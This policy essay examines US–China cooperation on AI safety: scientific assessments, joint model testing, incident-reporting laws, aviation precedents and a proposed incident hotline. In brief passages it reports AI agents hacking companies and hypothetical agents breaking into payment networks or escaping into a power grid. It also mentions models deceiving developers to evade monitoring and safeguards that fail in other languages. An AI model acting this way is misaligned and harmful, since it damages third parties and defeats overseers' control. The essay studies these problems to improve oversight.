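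### The science agreement of December 2024

The United States and China have had an agreement on scientific cooperation since January 1979, a few weeks after they established diplomatic relations. It lets government agencies arrange joint projects and sets rules on matters such as intellectual property. In December 2024 the Biden administration and China renewed it for five years, but with a narrower scope. The State Department said it covers only basic research and doesn't help to develop critical and emerging technologies. Glitchwire's *The Numbers That Frame Everything* lists AI and semiconductors among the technologies left out.

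The Strategist adds that the new text dropped provisions encouraging institutions to build ties outside government channels. In return for renewing the agreement, Washington obtained stronger terms on data sharing and the safety of visiting researchers.

The agreement governs cooperation between government agencies, so the exclusion doesn't forbid a professor at Stanford and another at Tsinghua from writing an AI paper together. But an American agency can't use the agreement as a framework for AI safety work with a Chinese ministry, and officials would need a separate arrangement, such as the AI dialogue. Negotiators could have written an exception for safety research into the 2024 text, but they would then have had to say where safety research ends and capability research begins.

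### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

Assessing a whole field requires broader agreement than publishing a joint paper, because many people must agree on what hundreds of results mean. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for such an assessment, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025.

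Bengio leads a team of writers and specialist contributors to the International AI Safety Report, with a secretariat in the UK's AI Security Institute. They summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. Outside experts comment on drafts, as does an advisory panel of representatives nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy.

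More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. In a Carnegie Endowment summary, Singer and Munga (2026) call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. China, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among its backers. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. The report contains no obligations, so the United States can't have declined because of them.

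American scientists could still contribute to the report, and Chinese scientists still use it. A text on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, cites it when describing fears that American and Chinese experts share. A shared reference like this is useful in unofficial talks because participants can start from a finding that neither government wrote. It is less useful to an American official whose government would not endorse it.

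### The United Nations scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write a yearly summary meant to inform policymakers without recommending policies.

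The Secretary-General chose 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

The United States and China nevertheless have two nationals each on the panel. The Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Bengio is also a member. The panel's first report was due at a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, about five months after its members were appointed. That is long enough to summarise what other assessments have found, but hardly enough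 to examine a disputed question from the beginning.

### Would government approval help?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control. Scientists write its long reports and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, while the scientists make sure the wording still matches the evidence.

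| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the scientists** | The chair and his team; governments nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General, with the Assembly's approval | An elected scientific bureau, mostly from government nominations |
| **Who settles the summary** | The chair and writers | The panel's members | Governments, with the scientists' agreement |
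| **How often** | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly | Every five to seven years |

Government approval gives a scientific finding political weight. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued for hours over whether human influence on the climate was "appreciable" or some weaker word, and settled on "discernible". Governments that had taken part could not easily claim afterward that the conclusion was the work of activists.

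When governments have to approve a scientific summary, it takes longer and leaves out findings. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of a climate report, because some of them feared the charts would be used against them in treaty talks. The charts appeared only in the longer report, which fewer people read. A similar meeting on AI could stall over a finding that open-weight models increase the risk of misuse, which would embarrass China, or that competition between companies makes them careless, which would embarrass the United States.

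AI also changes too fast for a six-year cycle. Bengio's team published two updates in October and November 2025 because it thought a yearly report would be out of date. Line-by-line approval of those updates would probably have taken longer than writing them.

Letting governments approve a report also doesn't guarantee that they will stay involved. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, along with dozens of other international bodies, even though the IPCC's process gave Washington a say over every sentence. For rivals, the scientists' own report is more feasible because it can go ahead when one of them loses interest.

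Governments could limit how much text needs their approval. American and Chinese officials might negotiate a single page on one technical question, such as whether current tests can identify a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. They would still argue about the wording, but a page is short enough to revise the following year.

### What the AI safety institutes have tested together

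The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats dropping "safety" from the name as part of Washington's turn away from AI safety. The new name also describes the members' joint work fairly well.

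| Exercise | Models | Languages | What members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | General knowledge, invention of facts missing from a supplied text, ability across languages | Small differences in method can change the scores |
| First half of 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Ten, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Responses to requests involving privacy, crime and intellectual property, and resistance to attempts to evade safeguards | Safeguards vary between languages; automated and human judges don't always agree |
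| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | Several | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or complete hacking tasks | Mostly about how to run such tests |

The second exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts. A model may refuse a dangerous question in English but answer it in another language, so a tester who knows only English could wrongly declare it safe. A second model often grades the answers because human graders are slow and expensive, but if it misreads Telugu, the score is wrong even when the test questions are good.

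These modest experiments compared methods more than they ranked models, and none tested whether a frontier model could help build a weapon. The published reports on the second and third exercises don't list the United States as a participant. Even friendly governments began joint testing with subjects that reveal few secrets.

China isn't a member of the network, so other institutes have tested models in Mandarin without a mainland Chinese partner. Since February 2025, China has had a rough counterpart to the safety institutes called the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI, but warn of domestic challenges and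 geopolitical tensions. As a group of institutions, the association can talk to foreign institutes easily enough, but it may find it harder to promise them access to a Chinese company's model.

### The exchange that Washington expects with Beijing

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on AI best practices to keep models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). By November he expected the more technical exchange on pre-release testing that The Straits Times reported. Neither government has published a list of tests, a timetable or the names of the institutes that would take part.

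The United States and China can already test each other's open-weight models without permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The center found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The finding may be right, but Chinese officials have reason to distrust a test that an American agency designed, ran and published during a technology race.

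A joint exercise could start with one open American model and one open Chinese model. Both teams would run the same prompts with the same settings and exchange every answer and score. If the Americans recorded a 10% failure rate on 200 prompts and the Chinese recorded 16% on another 200, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 14. With 1,000 prompts each, the same gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the teams could look for a difference in how they ran the test or judged the answers.

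The teams could leave out questions about weapons, since questions about fraud or false medical advice would be enough to show whether the two institutes measure the same thing. Using models that both sides can already download would avoid most of the risks of technical cooperation. But companies keep many of their most capable models closed, so the exercise would improve the tests without applying them to the systems that worry governments most.

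Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls for "AI safety in parallel" and presents it as modest and pragmatic. This approach suits testing well because each government could examine its own companies' closed models with a method both had tried on open ones, and tell the other how it tested without handing over a model. Whether to share the results would be a separate and harder decision.

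Unofficial contacts continue. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare how the United States and China regulate frontier AI, China Focus reports. Such meetings can help prepare for an official exchange, but they can't provide access to a company's unreleased model.

### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of scientific contact often cite the Pugwash conferences. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. They included Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. All came as individuals, although the Soviets could hardly have travelled without their government's approval. That made the Soviets less independent than the Americans, but more useful as a channel to Moscow.

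In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would detect secret underground nuclear tests with little need for inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The proposal was meant to help the two sides agree on a ban that covered underground tests, but negotiators still couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty left those tests out.

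Missile defence is better evidence of Pugwash's influence. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defences against missiles would drive the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders found this hard to accept, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still angrily rejected the argument when US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made it in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

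The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits contacts between scientists with helping to change Soviet minds. The Soviet Union also had strategic reasons to sign, because it feared an expensive competition in a technology where the Americans were ahead. Both explanations may be true, since scientists could explain why limits made sense while the American programme made those limits urgent.

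It is similarly hard to tell whether the International Dialogues on AI Safety influenced Xi Jinping. Chinese scientists warned about loss of control before he did, but the arrival of more powerful models could have changed his view without their warnings.

### Smallpox, and which came first

Cooperation against smallpox produced a clearer result. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Assembly in 1958. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived heat better than older kinds. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967, and American experts ran a large programme in West and Central Africa. The two superpowers continued to cooperate through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. In 1980 the Assembly declared the disease eradicated.

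In the Soviet and US–China cases, though, scientific contact mostly followed politics. The Soviet Union walked out of the World Health Organization in 1949 and returned only after Stalin's death, and the cooperation began after that. The United States and China established diplomatic relations before signing their science agreement, and large-scale joint research came later. When relations worsened, the two governments narrowed the agreement.

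Contact between scientists can still matter once politics allows cooperation. Zhdanov's proposal to eradicate smallpox needed people who could make vaccine, organise campaigns and check reports of new cases, and governments could not have trained them quickly. American and Chinese AI researchers who already know each other could also set up a joint test much faster than strangers could. This is a reason to protect ordinary academic contact even when it seems to have no diplomatic effect.

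Scientific collaboration is a poor reason to expect restraint elsewhere. While Soviet laboratories were supplying smallpox vaccine to the world, the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon. The weapons work continued after the disease was eradicated, when most countries had stopped vaccinating and their people had become more vulnerable. Soviet doctors did cooperate, but American officials would have been badly wrong to take that as evidence of how the Soviet military would behave.

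## How AI incidents are defined and reported within countries

The smallpox campaign depended on each country finding and reporting its own cases. Countries would have to do the same to share news of AI accidents, but these happen inside private companies. Developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased model. Unless a law makes companies report such events, a government may learn of them only from a victim, a leak or a press release.

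### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has the broadest definition in wide use. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard". For example, if a hospital's software recommends a fatal dose, the event is an incident if a nurse gives the dose and a hazard if the nurse spots the mistake first.

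Laws usually cover fewer kinds of incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents", which are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower still. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

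- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

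This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur without harm.

The OECD has also tried to standardise what incident reports contain. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They include what happened, who suffered harm and what the AI system was doing. Using the framework is voluntary. The OECD designed it to work with its own incident monitor, and the European Commission said it wanted its reporting rules to align with both. China isn't an OECD member, but it could use the same format.

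California only requires its reporting form to cover the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company can fill this in quickly, but an engineer at another company would learn very little from it about how to avoid the same failure.

### Who has to report, and when

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
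|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities, which notify the Commission | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| **EU code of practice** | Signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary code of July 2025; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
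| **California, SB 53** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Developers above the same threshold | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
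| **China, cybersecurity incident rules** | Organisations that run networks or online services in China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity, such as direct losses over 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | In force since November 2025 |
| **China, generative AI measures** | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Illegal content and illegal use | No fixed number of hours | The relevant authorities | In force since August 2023 |

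The EU AI Act's *Article 73* was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, and in July the EU postponed the rules for those systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even if Article 73 formally kept its original date, it has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

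The code of practice therefore matters more for frontier models at present. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. After its first report, a company sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that hasn't signed is still legally required to report, but can choose another way to show that it complies.

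New York's law borrows heavily from California's. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) uses the same four kinds of incident, so the two states differ mostly in timing. Illinois will have a similar law, with independent audits, from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

China's November 2025 rules cover damage to networks, data and online services from any cause, including software faults, and aren't specific to AI. They could apply to an AI agent that crashes a bank's servers, but would not apply to a chatbot that tells someone how to make a poison. The generative AI measures might cover the chatbot, since they require providers to report illegal content and users who break the law. Chinese authorities may therefore receive many reports of politically forbidden answers but comparatively few of models misbehaving in a laboratory.

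### One event under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company sells a coding agent. While working for a customer, the agent breaks into a payment company's network and shuts down its servers in San Francisco, Paris and Shanghai for an afternoon. Nobody is hurt, but the payment company loses the equivalent of 6 million yuan (less than a million dollars) in each city.

| | Does anyone have to report? | What could change the answer |
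|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Probably not: nobody died or was injured, and the damage is far below a billion dollars | The agent deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| **EU code of practice** | Yes: the developer, within five days, if it has signed the code and this counts as a serious breach | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure would cut the deadline to two days |
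| **China's cybersecurity rules** | Yes: the payment company, within four hours | The deadline would be one hour if the government classes the payment system as critical infrastructure |

The Chinese government would hear of the incident first, from a victim that may not know an AI agent was responsible. The EU would hear later, from a company that could explain the cause. California, where many of the leading developers are based, might not hear of it at all. If American and Chinese officials then compared records, they could easily fail to recognise that they were looking at the same event.

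The gaps depend on the facts of the case. If the agent only probed the servers and failed to get in, the OECD would probably call the event a hazard, and none of the three sets of rules would clearly require a report. If the product were instead a hiring tool that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, the EU's definition of a serious incident could cover the rejections, but SB 53 and China's cybersecurity rules would not.

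### Where reports get lost

An incident has to pass through five steps before anyone else can learn from it. A company detects it, decides whether it qualifies, and reports it. Someone then investigates it, and someone publishes the findings. If 70% of incidents survived each step, about 17% would end up as published lessons, and fixing one step completely would raise that to only 24%.

Companies miss some incidents because they can't see what their models are doing. A developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs from the people who download and run it, which is a particular problem in China, where open models are common. Legal wording can also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The 15-day reporting period in California's SB 53 begins when a developer "discovers" an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*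 lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. New York's reporting period also starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* warns that a company there can't safely wait for its investigation to finish. Both states also let members of the public report incidents, which could reveal some that a developer overlooked or ignored.

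More reports are probably lost in deciding whether an event qualifies than at any other step, because the thresholds are so high. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tighter rules want California to lower its threshold to cover more cases like the 2026 hackings by AI agents. But if every failed intrusion or odd answer required a report, a small state office could receive thousands and miss the important ones. A shorter form for near misses would reduce this problem, as would letting companies group similar events.

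Companies may also leave the worst part of an incident out of their reports. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator didn't mention the dragging, and the company later admitted filing a false report. The regulator already required companies to report crashes on a set form by a deadline, but it still got a misleading account because the company writing the report stood to lose from an accurate one.

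Developers can have a financial incentive not to report incidents. As a hypothetical example, if a report made a developer 1 percentage point more likely to lose a $200 million lawsuit, reporting would cost it $2 million on average. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and a developer pays it only if someone discovers the violation. Developers do face such lawsuits. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

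Both states keep incident reports out of public records requests, which protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid. But neither state's reporting law bars officials from using a report against the company that filed it. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. China's cybersecurity rules give organisations more reason to report, because one that took reasonable precautions, reported on time and limited the damage may get a lighter penalty or none.

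Almost all jurisdictions require little investigation of AI incidents. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to review each report, but not to find the incident's cause. New York's office may consider asking for more information after an incident, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The EU's Article 73 requires the provider itself to investigate, and forbids it from altering the system in ways that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. China requires a follow-up report within 30 days of dealing with an incident, covering its cause, who was responsible and what the organisation learned.

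Very little of the information in incident reports reaches other companies. From January 2027, California will send its legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents, and New York will start a year later. So few companies build frontier models that a detailed description of one incident would often identify the developer. To protect anonymity, officials may therefore publish little more than a count. Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish lessons from incidents.

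California's SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. The federal government has no comparable reporting law, so a warning to China about an American model could depend on a state office choosing to tell federal officials.

California may soon close some of these gaps. Experts advising Newsom recommended in November that companies report a wider range of incidents, and do so within 48 hours. Their report also proposes that the state investigate after every emergency shutdown of a model and update its safety guidance with the lessons, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

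### What public incident databases can show

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with news reports. Volunteers and editors add cases to the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020 and now has well over a thousand. The OECD's monitor uses software to find possible incidents in news articles.

These databases are good evidence that a type of failure has happened at least once. A company planning to sell a medical chatbot can look up how earlier ones went wrong. The databases are much weaker evidence of how often failures happen. Stanford's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI might have become more dangerous, more people might have used it, or journalists might have noticed a larger share of incidents. If there were 1,000 incidents in both years, the count would have risen by the same amount if journalists noticed 15% of them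 in 2023 and 23% in 2024.

News outlets cover celebrity deepfakes and crashes on public roads more than failures inside laboratories. Many of the reports are in English, and Chinese journalists work under censorship, so a low count for China could mean fewer incidents or fewer published stories. Officials shouldn't use counts based on news reports to judge which country is more careful.

### How aviation learns from accidents

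On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report near misses. Many didn't trust the agency because it could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing anything. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported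 them within ten days.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. NASA's analysts can warn airlines and airports about a confusing chart or a badly marked taxiway before it causes a fatal accident. Reporting is voluntary, so the totals, like those in the AI databases, don't measure how often mistakes happen. But the reports include near misses that no journalist would hear about. China's aviation sector has set up a similar confidential system.

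Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. It states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. Each can send a representative to take part. Investigators aim to send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year. They also send ICAO data in a standard format so analysts can compare accidents across countries.

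American law helps keep accident investigation separate from blame by barring the use of the official accident report as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. Courts can still decide who has to pay, but lawyers have to use other evidence.

Rival states also cooperate on air crash investigations. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing 132 people. Relations between China and the United States were poor at the time, but existing rules allowed American investigators to join the inquiry because the plane was American-made. They helped recover data from its flight recorders at their laboratory in Washington.

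However, the rules couldn't make China publish its findings. Three years after the crash, its aviation regulator still hadn't released a final report, and it responded to a request for information by saying that disclosure could endanger national security and social stability. Even with a treaty and decades of practice in aviation, a government can still withhold a politically sensitive finding. Similar rules for AI would probably work better for ordinary software failures than for those involving a military or a state-backed company.

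### Where the comparison with aviation fails

There is no agreed list of categories for AI incidents, whereas investigators and airlines broadly agree on the categories of aviation accident, such as a bird strike, a runway overrun or an engine failure. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, one company might record a security breach, another a misunderstood instruction and a third a loss of control. Totals based on their reports would be meaningless. The OECD framework helps because it collects the same basic facts from everyone, but it can't resolve researchers' disagreements about what caused a failure.

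The cause of an AI incident may be easier to find than the cause of a plane crash in one respect, because investigators can run the same model many times with the same instructions. To do this, they need the exact version of the model, its settings, its tools and its logs before the company makes changes. Article 73's rule against altering evidence helps here, although it doesn't apply to a purely internal experiment on an unreleased model.

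Aircraft makers sell the same planes in rival countries, so a fault in a Boeing endangers Chinese passengers, and China has a claim to know about it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. China's interest in a failure in an American model is therefore less direct, unless an AI agent attacks a Chinese network or Chinese developers are building something with the same weakness. The most useful reports to exchange would describe weaknesses that many models share, rather than a fault in one product.

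Liability is the hardest difference to deal with. The NASA system mainly protects individual pilots, controllers and mechanics who admit a mistake, and doesn't give an airline immunity after a crash. Protecting an AI company from every consequence of an incident it reports would go much further, and a careless developer could file reports to avoid paying its victims. A system closer to NASA's would let engineers report near misses in confidence to a body that can't fine anyone, while leaving victims free to sue. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, and Newsom's advisers want to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. But most pilots who write to NASA are describing their own mistakes, not accusing their employer of wrongdoing as whistleblowers usually do.

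## Warning a rival government about an AI incident

Once a government learns of an AI incident, through a reporting law or from the news, it may have to decide quickly whether to tell a rival. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes and enters the control system of a Chinese power grid. The US government didn't order this, but the Chinese engineers who find it will see an American program where American military hackers would want to be before a war. China's government might cut the connection and complain, or it might hack an American grid in response.

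A call from Washington could prevent the second response. But the caller would have to admit that an American company had lost control of its agent, and Chinese officials might not believe the explanation.

### When a government stays silent

A government that considers only its own interests should send a warning when

p × L > c

- p is the chance that, if it says nothing, the rival notices the incident and takes it for an attack.
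- L is what the sender loses if that happens, for example through retaliation.
- c is what the sender loses by disclosing the incident, such as embarrassment, lawsuits against the company or the exposure of a secret project.

The numbers below are invented.

| Incident in the rival's country | p | L | p × L | c | Better for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a hospital network | 20% | 500 | 100 | 30 | Warn |
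| An agent enters a closed part of a statistics website | 1% | 200 | 2 | 30 | Stay silent |
| An agent from a secret military project copies an arms maker's files | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | Stay silent |
| The same military agent enters the network that detects missile attacks | 30% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 400 | Warn |

The incidents at the hospital and the arms maker have the same expected loss of 100. The government reports the hospital's incident but hides the arms maker's because reporting it would expose a military project, even though hiding it leaves a one in ten chance that the rival thinks it is under attack. A warning channel will therefore work worst for military AI, unless the danger is so great that secrecy no longer matters.

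Governments will also warn too rarely, because the condition leaves out what the rival gains. If a warning about the statistics website were worth 40 to the rival, which could then repair the site, the two countries together would gain 42, and the sender would lose 30 from the disclosure. The sender would still stay silent, because its own share of the gain is only 2. A rule requiring both governments to warn would fix this if each expected to have about as many accidents as the other. For every pair of incidents, one in each country, each government would gain 2 from the warning it sent and 40 from the one it received, and lose 30 from its disclosure, leaving it 12 better off.

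Officials may also underestimate p, because they know they ordered no attack and find it hard to imagine how guilty they look. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. Few people in NATO had expected the exercise to frighten Soviet leaders, though historians still argue about how frightened they were.

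### Why a warning asks for little trust

A government can warn a rival about an AI incident without letting inspectors into its data centres, and it decides what the warning includes. The receiver can compare the warning with its own computer logs. If a government breaks its promise by staying silent, its rival is mostly left where it would have been without a warning channel, whereas a government that secretly breaks a cap on AI training might gain a lasting lead. A useful first message could contain only the time of the incident, the systems affected and whether the AI agent is still running.

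But rivals can abuse such a channel. A government could call a deliberate attack an accident. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer, carried private messages between Nikita Khrushchev and the Kennedy brothers. In 1962, he passed on assurances that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive, when in fact they included nuclear missiles.

How much a warning should reassure its receiver depends on how often attackers would send the same message. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the receiver thinks there is a 60% chance that an intrusion was an accident. Governments warn after 90% of accidents, and attackers send a false warning after 20% of attacks. A warning should then raise the receiver's estimate to 87%. If attackers also sent warnings after 90% of attacks, the estimate should stay at 60%.

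Senders also have less reason to give a warning that the receiver will doubt. If the call about the hospital lowers the chance of misreading only from 20% to 17%, it reduces the sender's expected loss by 3% of 500, or 15, but making the call brings a loss of 30. Senders therefore need evidence that an attacker would not want to give. They could tell the receiver how to recognise the agent in the receiver's logs, then shut the agent down at a stated time so that the receiver sees the activity stop. An attacker would have to give up the attack to do the same.

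Spies could also use the channel. If American officials ask whether China has noticed a certain AI agent, the answer would give them some idea of what Chinese defenders can detect. A false warning might show which systems the rival disconnects first. A detailed and honest warning could reveal what the sender's unreleased model can do. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

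### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before the September 2026 summit. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) quotes Bessent calling the talks "very successful", while China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". US officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met, as Kelly and colleagues point out, so the presidents were approving something their negotiators had already prepared.

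ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. Bessent added detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the speech from the Treasury's published text.

| Account | What the channel is for | What the wording leaves open |
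|---|---|---|
| White House, 25 September | "SI incidents" | How bad an incident must be, and whose it must be |
| China's State Council, 26 September | "AI incidents" | The same |
| UDN, on the September talks | Major sudden AI incidents | What counts as major |
| Bessent, 10 November | Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving the sender's own models | What counts as serious, and how fast is prompt |

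Bessent's version is the narrowest. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, Beijing might know less about the incident than Washington did. If an American company's agent ran on the same model and escaped, it isn't clear which government would have to warn the other. The September texts cover both cases in principle because they don't specify whose model is involved.

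The White House also wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides were setting up. Chinese coverage has concentrated on the dialogue. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports what Bessent said about guarding against shared risks but leaves out the alerts, though the omission may mean nothing in a short news story.

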